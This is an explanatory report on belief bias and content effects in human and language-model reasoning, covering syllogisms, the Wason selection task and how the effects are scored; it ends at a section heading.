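# Abstract logic and familiar content in language model reasoning: accuracy, belief bias and how to detect it

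## Logical form, content and what was found in people

A content effect is a change in how accurately a reasoner judges the logic of an argument when the subject matter changes but the logical form stays the same. Psychologists have reported such effects in people since at least the 1920s, mostly using short puzzles about categories and rules. In the 2020s researchers began giving the same kinds of puzzle to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and found that many of them make mistakes on the same kinds of problem as people do. Researchers still disagree about how similar the models are to people in this respect, and about whether the strongest recent models still show content effects. This report describes the human experiments first because the research on models took its tests, vocabulary and some of its statistical practices from them.

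### Validity and plausibility

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, whether or not anyone believes the conclusion. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) opens with an example that many people get wrong: all flowers have petals, all roses have petals, therefore all roses are flowers. All three statements are true, but the argument is invalid. The flaw is obvious in an argument with the same form but different nouns: all birds have eyes, all cats have eyes, therefore all cats are birds.

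A statement, here usually the conclusion, is plausible if it is true or believable in the real world. Psychologists tend to write "believable" where researchers on language models write "plausible". Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, simplify this by counting a statement as plausible if it is factually true. An argument can be valid or invalid, and its conclusion plausible or implausible, which makes four combinations. The examples below are lightly reworded from Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, whose design most later experiments copy.

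| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| Invalid | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |

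The flaw in the invalid argument with the plausible conclusion takes a moment to see. In a world where some cigarettes are cheap but only expensive cigarettes are addictive, and nothing else is, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. One such possible world is enough to make an argument invalid, however different it is from ours.

A problem is belief-consistent when world knowledge gives the correct logical answer, as with a valid argument that has a plausible conclusion or an invalid argument that has an implausible one. It is belief-violating when world knowledge gives the wrong answer, because the argument is valid but the conclusion is implausible, or the argument is invalid but the conclusion is plausible. An abstract problem, such as "No A are B, some C are B, so some C are not A", uses letters, so world knowledge gives no answer. If invented words replace the letters,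 it is usually called a nonsense problem.

The two belief-violating kinds of argument differ in their premises. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have at least one false premise, so the reader has to accept something untrue, such as "no addictive things are cheap", before reaching the conclusion. The premises of an invalid argument with a true conclusion can all be true, as in the roses example.

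### Syllogisms and existential import

All of these arguments are syllogisms. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion. It relates three terms, one of which appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. Each statement takes one of four shapes: all X are Y, no X are Y, some X are Y, or some X are not Y. With four possible shapes for each of the three statements and four ways to place the shared term, there are 256 forms.

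How many of the 256 forms are valid depends on whether "all A are B" is read as implying that some A exist. Traditional logic makes this assumption, called existential import. With it 24 forms are valid, and without it, as in modern logic, 15 are. The other nine all draw a "some" conclusion from two premises that contain only "all" or "no". One example is "all dragons are reptiles, all dragons breathe fire, so some reptiles breathe fire". In modern logic, both premises are true because no dragons exist, but the conclusion is false, so the form is invalid.

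The assumption that every category has members affects which answers are marked wrong. Both of the valid syllogisms that Bertolazzi and colleagues use as illustrations need it; one runs from "all labradors are canines" and "all labradors are dogs" to "some dogs are canines". A model that learned modern logic, which does not make this assumption, and answers "invalid" is marked wrong for a reason unrelated to belief. The cigarette syllogisms do not need the assumption, because one premise already states that something exists. Published counts of valid syllogisms also depend on what is counted. Bertolazzi and colleagues count pairs of premises, assume that every category has members, and accept a conclusion with its terms in either order. By this method, 27 of the 64 pairs support a valid conclusion.

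### What people accept

Evans and colleagues ran three experiments with students at Plymouth Polytechnic. In most conditions, the premises were in a passage of about 80 words, written like a newspaper item on a topic such as police dogs or smoking. The students had to assume the passage was true and say whether a given conclusion necessarily followed. The figures are the percentage who said it did.

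| Type of problem | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Valid, implausible | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Invalid, plausible | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Invalid, implausible | 8 | 13 | 6 |

The third row shows the famous result. In the first experiment, people accepted arguments with plausible conclusions exactly as often when the arguments were invalid as when they were valid. They were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed and 27% of the time when the two conflicted, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The gap was smaller in the later experiments, at 87% against 48% in the second and roughly 92% against 43% in the third.

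Belief bias, the tendency to accept believable conclusions as valid and reject unbelievable ones, was already an old claim, and the experiments were mostly an attempt to rule out other explanations. People often misread "all A are B" as "all B are A", so the premises used only "no" and "some" statements, which mean the same when reversed. One group saw only the premises, in case the newspaper prose was distracting people, and did much the same. In case people had misunderstood the task, participants in Experiment 3 were told twice that the question was about logical necessity, and they still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions.

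The students accepted more valid than invalid arguments overall, but most of the difference came from arguments with implausible conclusions. Evans and colleagues found that what the students said while thinking aloud fitted badly with the idea that people accept what they already believe and scrutinise only the rest. Even students who worked forward from the premises sided with belief on 54% of invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, against 30% of valid arguments with implausible ones, so failure to look at the premises was not the only problem. Two other explanations remained. One is that readers may feel free to let belief decide when a conclusion is compatible with the premises but doesn't follow from them. The other is that the materials were unbalanced. Raters put the "true" conclusions near the top of a seven-point scale but the "false" ones only about a point below the middle,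 so belief had a stronger influence in one direction. Anyone who builds a test for models faces the same problem of balancing the materials.

There is also little sign that the students divided into those who followed logic and those who followed belief. Experiment 3 gave each person two valid problems with implausible conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one of them, 9 accepted the other; of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other. Both logic and belief seem to influence each person, and a single answer barely helps predict that person's next one. Later work has also found the basic effect of conflict. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that 157 participants answered conflicting syllogisms more slowly and less accurately.

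### The Wason selection task

In the other classic puzzle, which Peter Wason devised in 1966, people test a rule instead of an argument. They see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible faces are E, K, 4 and 7. They must say which cards they need to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

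The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. E might have an odd number behind it, and 7 might have a vowel. The 4 cannot break the rule, which does not require even numbers to have vowels behind them, and the K is irrelevant. Fewer than one person in ten chose correctly in Wason's experiments.

A common wrong answer is E and 4, the cards that the rule mentions. Jonathan Evans named this error "matching bias" in 1972. Wason thought people were looking for cases that would confirm the rule. The two explanations predict different choices when the rule contains a "not". If the rule is "if a card has a vowel on one side, it does not have an even number on the other", E and 4 become the correct choice, so someone who merely matches words answers correctly. A test made up of such rules would overstate the reasoning ability of any person or model that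 relies on matching.

In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine that they were police officers checking for underage drinkers. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over the legal age, and the cards showed a beer, a soft drink, an age above the limit and an age below it. Most people see at once that they should check the beer and the age below the limit, which correspond to E and 7. The science magazine Nautilus reports a success rate of 75%.

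Familiar content has helped people in some studies but not others. In earlier work, British participants did better when the cards were about travel, or about an old postal rule that tied the cost of a stamp to whether the envelope was sealed. Griggs and Cox gave the travel and postage versions to Americans and could not reproduce the benefit, as Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* recounts. One explanation is that content helps when it reminds people of a case where the rule was broken, and Americans had no memories of that postal rule. If so, a correct answer is partly recall, and the success rate does not measure reasoning alone.

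In 1992, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed instead that people are good at catching cheats, those who take a benefit without meeting its condition, even when the rule is new to them. Their critics pointed out that the two versions set different tasks. People given letters and numbers must find out whether a rule is true, while people given the bar version accept the rule and must find out who is breaking it. This criticism seems right, so the gap between 10% and 75% does not cleanly measure the effect of content. The same problem affects an experiment described by InThinking, a revision site for students, in which people played a store manager checking that a supervisor had signed for every purchase over $30. Nearly 70% chose correctly. The site attributes this to familiarity, but, like the bar version, the task involves finding someone who broke a rule about permission.

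### Three comparisons under one name

People use "content effect" for all of these results, although the results involve at least three different comparisons. They then describe whoever shows less of the effect as "better on abstract logic".

Evans and colleagues compared belief-consistent with belief-violating problems, both about familiar things. Someone who does equally well on both kinds has kept belief out of their judgments. The three experiments did not test whether the same person can also solve abstract problems, which use letters in place of familiar things.

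The postage studies compared familiar with abstract material. The result of such a comparison depends on which familiar problems are used. For example, a hypothetical model might correctly judge 95% of valid-plausible syllogisms, 65% of valid-implausible ones, 90% of invalid-implausible ones and 60% of invalid-plausible ones. It would average 92.5% on belief-consistent problems, where the plausibility of the conclusion matches the validity of the argument, 62.5% on belief-violating problems and 77.5% on the two together. If it also scored 80% on abstract problems, a researcher who used only belief-consistent familiar problems would find that it reasons worse in the abstract. A researcher who used only belief-violating problems, or an equal mix of the two, would find that it reasons better.

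The drinking-age version compares a social rule with an arbitrary one. An arbitrary rule can be about ordinary things ("if I go to Leeds, I take the train"), so it need not be abstract in the sense that people have no beliefs about its content. In this comparison, being better on abstract logic means doing as well on an arbitrary rule as on one that somebody has a motive to break. We can't use any one of the three results to predict the other two.

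### Scoring the effect

For the comparison between belief-consistent and belief-violating problems there is a convenient single number. Bertolazzi and colleagues define the content effect score, CE, from the four accuracies:

CE = ½ × [(valid-plausible − valid-implausible) + (invalid-implausible − invalid-plausible)]

Each bracket measures how much accuracy rises when plausibility favours the correct answer, one for valid arguments and one for invalid ones. For the invented model the brackets are 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30 and 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, so CE = 0.30. A reasoner who judged only by plausibility would score 1, and one whose accuracy did not depend on plausibility would score 0. A negative score means a bias against believable conclusions. Applying the same formula to the acceptance rates of Evans and colleagues gives 0.65, about 0.39 and about 0.50 for their three experiments. The score for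 the first experiment is the average of two quite different brackets, 0.46 and 0.84.

A CE of 0 does not show that a model reasons well. A model that answers "valid" to everything gets 100% on both kinds of valid problem and 0% on both kinds of invalid problem, so each bracket is zero and CE = 0. On a set with equal numbers of valid and invalid problems, its accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. This is an extreme case of response bias, a tendency to give one answer regardless of the problem. Milder cases are more misleading. A model that nearly always says "valid" has little room to say it more often for plausible conclusions, and its CE will be small for that reason alone. The right baseline for accuracy is also not always 50%. About 58% of the syllogisms that Bertolazzi and colleagues used are invalid, so a model could reach 58% there by calling every one invalid. Reports of CE should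 therefore include overall accuracy, and preferably all four accuracies.

### Why psychologists dispute difference scores

CE is the average rate at which a model says "valid" to plausible conclusions minus the average rate at which it says "valid" to implausible ones. The formula reduces to this because accuracy on an invalid problem is one minus the rate of saying "valid" to it. The invented model says "valid" to 95% and 40% of the plausible problems, an average of 67.5%, and to 65% and 10% of the implausible ones, an average of 37.5%. The difference is again 0.30.

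Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, apply the same algebra to a score used in brain-imaging studies, accuracy on belief-consistent problems minus accuracy on belief-violating ones. On a balanced set, this score equals CE. Researchers had taken it as a sign of two competing mental systems, but Rotello and Heit showed that it can arise without any beliefs. In an experiment on abstract syllogisms, one group was told that 85% of the conclusions were valid and another that only 15% were. Both groups saw the same problems, half of them valid, but the first group said "valid" more often. If the first group's answers are treated as responses to "plausible" problems and the second group's as responses to "implausible" ones, accuracy is 74% on belief-consistent problems and 44% on belief-violating ones, a content effect of 0.30 even though the syllogisms were abstract.

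CE still works as a measure of belief bias, which is the tendency to say "valid" more readily when one believes the conclusion. But it does not measure a loss of reasoning ability, the capacity to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

Psychologists had long used another difference score, the interaction index, for that question. It is the gap between acceptance of valid and of invalid arguments when conclusions are plausible, minus the same gap when they are implausible. In the first experiment of Evans and colleagues, the index is (0.92 − 0.92) − (0.46 − 0.08) = −0.38. The standard interpretation was that people reason better about conclusions they disbelieve, and psychologists proposed several theories to explain why.

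*Assessing the Belief Bias Effect with ROCs* (Dube, Rotello and Heit, 2010) argued that the interaction between validity and believability needs no explanation in terms of reasoning. The paper used signal detection theory, a model of how people make yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence. In this model, each argument strikes the reader as more or less strong, with valid ones a little stronger on average, and the reader says "valid" when the impression passes some threshold. Suppose that the impressions of valid and invalid arguments follow bell curves one standard deviation apart. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, the reader accepts 69% of the valid arguments and 31% of the invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. If plausible conclusions lead the reader to lower the threshold by one standard deviation, the rates become 93% and 69%, a gap of 24 points. The interaction index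 is then −0.14, even though the reader's ability to tell valid from invalid has not changed. The gap shrinks because acceptance of valid arguments had less room to rise before reaching 100%.

The index is reliable only if lowering the threshold for accepting an argument raises acceptance of valid and invalid arguments by the same amount. A plot of one acceptance rate against the other is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC), and the index assumes that it is a straight line. Dube and colleagues plotted ROCs from confidence ratings in three experiments and found that they were curved. They concluded that the supposed difference in accuracy was a statistical false positive and that belief bias "is simply a response bias effect".

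This does not by itself overturn the 1983 result, but the evidence for that result is weaker than the −0.38 suggests. Each 92% figure in the first experiment represents 22 of 24 people. On the simplest signal detection model, if ability were unchanged, a threshold lax enough for 22 people to accept the invalid arguments would have led almost all 24 to accept the valid ones, so only two people's answers distinguish a change in ability from a change in threshold alone.

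Later work by Trippas, Kellen and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believability does not in general change how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones, though it appears to for some people, depending on their reasoning ability. They also object to the phrase "response bias", because the data cannot distinguish a reader who lowers the threshold for accepting plausible conclusions from one to whom all arguments for plausible conclusions feel stronger. In *The SDT model of belief bias*, Trippas, Handley and Verde found an effect of believability on accuracy with complex syllogisms but not with simple ones.

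Another solution is to remove the threshold for saying "valid" from the task. In *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, participants saw two syllogisms side by side and had to pick the valid one, so a general readiness to say "valid" could not affect their accuracy. The belief effect disappeared. It returned when participants could view only one set of premises at a time, and they were then more accurate on unbelievable conclusions, as older theories had claimed. How the syllogisms are presented can therefore determine whether belief affects the quality of people's reasoning or only their willingness to call an argument valid.

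## The view that models reason with content, as people do

On one view, language models handle logic problems much as people do. They follow the form of an argument to some extent, but their knowledge of its subject biases their answers towards what is believable. Most of the case for this view goes back to work by a group at Google DeepMind. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues tested only models. They later added human participants, adapted the questions so that people and models could take the same test, and published the results in PNAS Nexus as *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024).

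The five models in their main experiments are now several generations old. Chinchilla, PaLM 2-M and PaLM 2-L came from Google and its DeepMind laboratory and were trained only to predict text. Flan-PaLM 2 is PaLM 2-L further trained to follow instructions, and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct ("GPT-3.5" from here on) is an OpenAI model also trained to follow instructions. None of the five wrote out reasoning before answering. The strongest recent models show almost no content effect on problems like these, but researchers still dispute what explains the older models' results.

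### Three tasks with interchangeable content

The classic puzzles may have appeared in the models' training text, so Lampinen and colleagues wrote new ones. In each of three tasks, they kept the logic fixed and changed the subject matter.

The easiest task, called natural language inference in the study, is to finish a comparison. Given "if seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are", the solver chooses between "smaller than seas" and "bigger than seas". The belief-violating version starts from "if seas are smaller than puddles", which makes "bigger than seas" correct. The nonsense version uses made-up words such as "vuffs" and "feps". There were 78 questions of each kind.

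The researchers wrote twelve clusters of four syllogisms. Each cluster uses the same three terms to make a valid and an invalid argument for a plausible conclusion, and a valid and an invalid argument for an implausible one. One valid argument with a plausible conclusion is "No flowers are animals. All reptiles are animals. Therefore, no flowers are reptiles." For the nonsense version, the researchers replaced the nouns with invented words. The dispute over existential import does not affect the marking here, because none of the twelve valid arguments printed in the appendix depends on existential import.

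The third task was the Wason selection task, with about a dozen realistic rules and a dozen arbitrary ones. In one realistic example, a parent checks that children who are playing games have finished their homework. One arbitrary rule was "if the cards have a plural word then they must have a positive emotion", with cards showing "crises", "dog", "happiness" and "anxiety". The right choice is "crises" and "anxiety". Everyone had to pick exactly two cards, so a random guess succeeds one time in six.

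The human participants were 985 native English speakers in the United Kingdom, recruited online in 2023. Each person saw only one question from each task, so that practice on one card puzzle could not help with the next. The first 625 did so badly on the card puzzle that the researchers offered the other 360 a 50 pence bonus for a correct choice, but the bonus made little difference.

### Simple comparisons

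People got about 97.5% of the comparisons right. PaLM 2-M, PaLM 2-L and Flan-PaLM 2 were close to perfect, and none of them differed by more than one question between the belief-consistent and belief-violating versions. GPT-3.5 scored 96% and 94%, Chinchilla 96% and 87%. (The study plots most of its accuracies without printing them. These figures, and those below, follow from the test statistics and regression tables in the 2022 preprint's appendix.)

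Lampinen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of content on accuracy in people or in any model. They had expected little effect, because content matters more when the logic is hard. For Chinchilla, though, the null result is weaker than it appears, because their chi-squared test only compares 75 and 68 correct answers with an even split. It ignores the mistakes, which rose from 3 to 10. A test that includes them gives a p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if content made no difference) of about 0.04, or 0.08 with the usual correction for small samples. Chinchilla also showed a much stronger content effect when the researchers removed the instructions before each question.

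### Syllogisms

All those tested showed a large effect on the syllogisms. The last column gives the content effect score (CE), which here is the first column minus the second.

| | Accuracy, belief-consistent | Accuracy, belief-violating | CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 83% | about 44% | 0.39 |
| Chinchilla | 75% | 44% | 0.31 |
| PaLM 2-M | 85% | 27% | 0.58 |
| PaLM 2-L | 94% | 50% | 0.44 |
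| Flan-PaLM 2 | 92% | 50% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 46% | 0.23 |

The human score is within the range of the three 1983 experiments, and the models score both above and below it. Larger size improved accuracy but did not remove the bias. PaLM 2-L was more accurate than PaLM 2-M on both kinds of problem but still had a CE of 0.44. Comparing Flan-PaLM 2 with PaLM 2-L suggests that instruction tuning changed almost nothing.

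A score of 50% on belief-violating problems looks like guessing, but it wasn't. For three of the models the test statistics also pin down how often the model answered "valid" to each of the four types of argument. (A mirror-image set of counts would fit the statistics equally well, but these models were good at recognising valid arguments, which rules it out.)

| Answered "valid" | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible |
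|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 90% | about 61% | about 73% | about 24% |
| PaLM 2-L | 100% | 96% | 96% | 13% |
| Flan-PaLM 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 63% |

Flan-PaLM 2 called every argument with a plausible conclusion valid, but it could tell valid from invalid arguments very well when the conclusion was implausible. Its 50% accuracy is the average of 100% on valid arguments with implausible conclusions and 0% on invalid arguments with plausible ones. People have a weaker form of the same asymmetry, but they also rejected nearly 40% of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions, which these three models hardly ever did. The models' bias therefore consisted almost entirely of accepting invalid arguments. GPT-3.5 has the smallest CE in the first table mainly because it called nearly every argument valid.

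PaLM 2-M and Chinchilla behaved differently. Lampinen and colleagues describe both as going by the content of the conclusion more than by the logic.

The objection that psychologists raised against the human data also applies here. Flan-PaLM 2's interaction index is (1.00 − 1.00) − (1.00 − 0.17) = −0.83, more than twice the size of the −0.38 from the first 1983 experiment. But the model accepted every argument with a believable conclusion, valid or invalid. Acceptance rates of 100% cannot show whether it failed to distinguish valid from invalid arguments or distinguished them but had a very low threshold for saying "valid".

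A side experiment on Chinchilla favours the second possibility, at least for that model. The researchers gave it the premises and every candidate conclusion, and asked it to choose the one that followed instead of answering "valid" or "invalid". When its answers were scored by plain probability, it was highly accurate and showed relatively little bias. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to the weaker belief bias that people show in forced-choice tests.

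The PaLM models still followed the logic fairly well when the arguments used nonsense words. GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla called almost every argument with nonsense words valid, whatever its form, so removing the content did not reveal an ability to judge arguments by form alone. People also leaned slightly towards "valid" on these arguments, but their answers depended somewhat on the form.

### The Wason task

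People did poorly on the card task. About 9% chose the right pair for a typical arbitrary rule and about 19% for a typical realistic one, when guessing would give 17%. Among those who spent more than 80 seconds, the figures were roughly 16% and 38%. The models did better, averaging a little under 25% on arbitrary rules and around 60% on realistic ones. The advantage for realistic rules was statistically significant in people, Chinchilla, PaLM 2-L and GPT-3.5. It fell just short of significance in PaLM 2-M and Flan-PaLM 2, whose accuracy varied widely from rule to rule.

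Some of that variation is hard to explain. The skydiving rule (clients who go skydiving must have a parachute) is as realistic as any in the set, but models and participants all did badly on it. Models and slower participants did well on an arbitrary rule that pairs French words with positive numbers, and Lampinen and colleagues say they do not know why.

It is doubtful that believable content made the realistic rules easier. Each came with a sentence of context in which someone, such as a parent or a museum curator, has to make sure a rule is being followed, so the comparison has the same weakness as the one with the drinking-age version. The researchers did rule out another explanation. They asked Chinchilla which card matched each half of a rule, for instance whether "surgeon" or "janitor" better fits "work as a doctor", and it did no worse with arbitrary rules than with realistic ones.

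They also tested altered versions of the realistic rules. Shuffled rules joined unrelated halves, as in "if they are doctors, then they must have a parachute". Nobody believes such a rule, yet the models scored well above chance on these, and the PaLM 2 models did better on them than on the sensible originals. This counts against the idea that a rule has to be believable to be easy. Performance was close to chance on rules that contradicted common knowledge, such as "if the clients are skydiving, then they must have a wetsuit". The right cards for this rule are "skydiving" and "parachute", because a skydiver with only a parachute breaks it. Anyone who falls back on the real-world requirement will turn over "wetsuit" instead of "parachute". So knowledge of the world hurt performance when it pointed to the wrong card, and the benefit of realistic rules seems to come at least as much from the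 things they mention or how they are framed as from their believability.

The models did better on rules in nonsense words than on arbitrary rules, by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with a 32-point advantage for realistic rules. Some PaLM 2 models did as well on nonsense rules as on realistic ones. However, the nonsense rules were also simpler, as Lampinen and colleagues note, so these results may not mean that models reason better without familiar content. The nonsense rules had the form "if the cards have more bem, then they must have less stope", with cards reading "more bem", "less bem", "more stope" and "less stope". The solver can match these cards to the rule word for word, without having to know that "crises" is a plural or that anxiety is not a positive emotion.

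People and models differ most in their mistakes. The usual human error was matching bias. On arbitrary rules, the faster participants chose the two matching cards about 60% of the time, compared with roughly 20% to 35% for the models. In a third to a half of their answers, the models chose an irrelevant card, the one on which the "if" part of the rule is false (K in the classic version), together with one of the "then" cards. The faster participants did this in about a tenth of their answers. If models had simply learned to approach this puzzle as people do, they should also have picked up matching bias, the best-known mistake people make on it.

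### Correcting for the answer a model prefers anyway

Nobody asked the models to write an answer and then marked it. The researchers computed how probable each model found each of the permitted answers as a continuation of the question. The difficulty with this method is that a model may find "this argument is valid" a likelier sentence than "this argument is invalid" before it has seen any argument. For the syllogisms and the cards they therefore applied a correction. For each answer *a* they calculated

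p(*a* | question) − p(*a* | baseline prompt)

where the baseline prompt contains the instructions and the word "Answer:" but no question. The answer with the largest increase counts as the model's choice. Suppose a model gives "valid" a probability of 0.80 after the baseline prompt and 0.70 after a particular argument, while "invalid" goes from 0.20 to 0.30. On plain probability the model answers "valid". With the correction it answers "invalid", because that is the answer the argument made more likely.

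The model's prior preference was not subtracted for the comparisons, because each answer is itself a statement, such as "smaller than seas", and subtracting the preference would remove the bias under study.

Without the correction, several models called every syllogism valid. Flan-PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5 did not, but both still accepted more arguments when the conclusions were plausible. When the researchers also dropped the instructions, the overall bias towards answering "valid" shrank and strong content effects appeared. Results changed more on the card task. Chinchilla got worse, but PaLM 2-L rose above 75% accuracy on every kind of rule, including arbitrary and nonsense ones. Every model that scored above chance still did better on realistic rules. The pattern of errors also changed, in some cases becoming more like that of humans.

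The scoring therefore doesn't explain the direction of the content effect, because a correction that subtracts the same amount from every argument can't create a preference for plausible conclusions. The size of the effect is less certain, since it depends on whether the scores are corrected. PaLM 2-L appears unable to handle arbitrary rules when only the corrected scores are considered, but appears to handle them well on the uncorrected ones.

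Five worked examples in the prompt barely reduced Chinchilla's bias on syllogisms. On the card task, they widened the gap between realistic and arbitrary rules, because Chinchilla improved more on the realistic ones. The 2024 version of the study adds early Gemini models, which behaved similarly. It also adds a small open model, Gemma 7B, which had low accuracy and a strong bias on syllogisms.

### Agreement problem by problem

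Two solvers can have the same average bias but get different questions wrong, so Lampinen and colleagues also compared people and models on individual problems. They controlled for the type of problem, such as valid with an implausible conclusion, and asked whether the problems that people found harder within a type were also harder for models. On syllogisms, when people were 10 points more accurate on one problem than on another of the same type, models were about 5 points more accurate on it. The link was weaker but still significant for the simple comparisons, and there was no reliable link for the card problems.

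I would not lean heavily on the syllogism result.

The evidence for this view rests on 71 problems, and the regression counts each one five times, once per model, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The problems within a type also differ in logical form, so the same forms may be hard for both people and models, even if they don't use content in the same way.

The study also compared the models' confidence with people's speed. It measured confidence as the gap between a model's best and second-best answer, using corrected log-probability for the syllogisms. Models were more confident when they were right and less confident when a conclusion contradicted belief. With correctness and content held constant, they were also less confident on the problems that people answered slowly. When people took twice as long on a problem, the models' confidence was about 0.37 standard deviations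 lower on the comparisons and 0.29 lower on the syllogisms, though the syllogism result only just reached significance. The cards again showed no link. Longer or more awkward sentences could produce the same pattern, since they slow readers down and may also make models less confident, and the regression does not control for length.

### Human errors on neutral content

In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Eisape, Tessler and colleagues (2023) tested whether models share the errors that people make on logical form alone. They used trios of nouns with no obvious connection, such as hunters, analysts and swimmers, so that belief could not explain a mistake. They covered all 64 pairs of premises with 30 trios each, and asked PaLM 2 models of four sizes to think step by step and choose from the eight possible conclusions. The human answers came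 from an earlier online experiment in which 139 people worked through all 64 pairs, with "nothing follows" as a ninth option.

On the 27 pairs that support a conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75% of the time. Accuracy generally rose with model size, although the largest model did slightly worse than the second largest. The forms the models failed to solve were all ones that people find hard, but the larger models solved several that people usually get wrong.

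One error that models share with people involves word order. When the premises run from A to B and then from B to C, people prefer conclusions that run from A to C, even where the reverse is just as valid. All four models showed this preference somewhat more strongly than people did, and its strength did not clearly rise or fall with model size.

People's wrong answers to most hard syllogisms are scattered, but on a few nearly everybody gives the same wrong answer. These shared errors are fallacies in a narrow sense of the word. Given "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", most people conclude that no artists are chemists, which is wrong because an artist can be a chemist without being a baker. Only 3% gave the answer that Eisape and colleagues count as correct, that some chemists are not artists. That answer assumes that at least one baker exists, but the popular answer is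 wrong even with that assumption. The three clearest human fallacies also stood out in the models' answers, and the larger models were somewhat more prone to such fallacies than the smaller ones. Models of every size had very low accuracy on the artists-and-bakers form.

The claim that the larger models are more logical than people needs a large qualification, because the models almost never gave the right answer for the other 37 pairs, which is "nothing follows". People are also reluctant to give this answer, but much less so. A model that gets 75% of the 27 pairs with a valid conclusion and none of the other 37 is right on about 32% of the whole set. The step-by-step prompt made this problem worse, but the researchers describe another way of asking that does get models to answer "nothing follows".

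Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, was about as accurate as people overall and had the same word-order preference. But its models did poorly on syllogisms with the premises "some A are B, all B are C", which people find easy, so models and people can have similar average accuracy while making errors on different problems.

### Reasoning as a matter of degree

Lampinen and colleagues conclude from their results that abstract reasoning may be "a graded, content-sensitive capacity in both humans and models". They were answering critics who had taken mistakes of this kind as a sign that language models do not really reason. Those critics assume that reasoning means manipulating symbols without regard to what they stand for. By that standard most people do not reason either, since they too do better with familiar situations. On the graded view, it makes more sense to ask how reliably a person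 or model reasons, about what and under which conditions, than whether they reason at all.

The argument works as a reply to the critics, because content effects can't disqualify models from reasoning unless they also disqualify people. It does not establish that people and models reach their answers in the same way, and the card errors suggest that on at least one task they do not.

The study also bears on the old idea in psychology that people have a fast intuitive system and a separate slow one for explicit reasoning. Belief bias and the Wason task were among the main reasons for proposing two systems. Some AI researchers have concluded that a language model can only act as the fast system and needs a separate symbolic program to act as the slow one. Lampinen and colleagues reply that a single network gave both biased and logical answers, and that asking a strong model to reason step by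 step on the Wason task moved it from a strong bias to fairly high accuracy on arbitrary and nonsense rules. Reaching that accuracy evidently doesn't require a separate symbolic system. Test scores cannot settle whether something like two procedures exists inside the one network.

### Copied errors or believable text

Lampinen and colleagues suggest two ways a model could acquire a belief bias. It may copy the bias from people, who write down bad arguments for things they believe, by learning to predict their text. Or it may develop the bias independently, because most of what people write is believable, so giving believable statements higher probability improves its predictions.

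The second idea could hold even if the training text contained no bad arguments. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model judges logical form correctly 70% of the time, and that in its training text 90% of the conclusions that follow are believable, against 50% of those that do not. The model is then given an argument that seems valid but has an unbelievable conclusion. If valid and invalid arguments are equally common, its judgement of the form gives odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33 to 1, in favour of "valid". The unbelievable conclusion gives odds of 0.5 to 0.1, or 5 to 1, in favour of "invalid". Together, the odds of "valid" are 2.33 ÷ 5 = 0.47 to 1, a probability of 32%, so the model should answer "invalid". It will be wrong on many belief-violating problems even though it is making the best use of the information it has.

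If the model's accuracy at judging logical form rises to 99%, the same calculation gives odds of 99 ÷ 5, or about 20 to 1, in favour of "valid". On this account, the bias should fade as models get better at logic, even if their training text stays the same. If models instead copy the bias from human text, those that predict the text better should reproduce human errors more faithfully, unless later training corrects them.

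The existing results are mixed. The fallacies in the work of Eisape and colleagues look like copying, since the content was neutral and larger models were more prone to them. The word-order preference is less clear, because a model could learn it from flawless prose, where a writer who starts with artists tends to keep writing about artists. The card errors count against copying, though they depend partly on the scoring.

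To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to control what a model learns from. Lampinen and colleagues call for experiments that manipulate the training text, but they did not run one. A suitable experiment would train small models from scratch on artificial text about an invented world, including plain statements of fact so that the models have beliefs that could bias them. In the first text, every argument would be valid and most conclusions would be true. In the second, true and false conclusions would be equally common among the arguments, but the writers would accept invalid arguments for true conclusions as often as people do. A bias after training on the first text could not come from copied errors, because the text would contain none. A bias after training on the second would point to copying, provided that a third text, with balanced conclusions and no errors, did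 not also produce it. The models would also have to be imperfect at logic when tested because, by the calculation above, a model that had mastered the argument forms would show little bias even if believable text were the cause.

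## The view that the strongest models now follow form

Several groups now report scores that fit the prediction that belief bias fades as models get better at logic. They attribute the content effects seen in 2022 to weaker models and argue that the best current models judge an argument by its form, sometimes more strictly than users would like.

### Fourteen models on forty syllogisms

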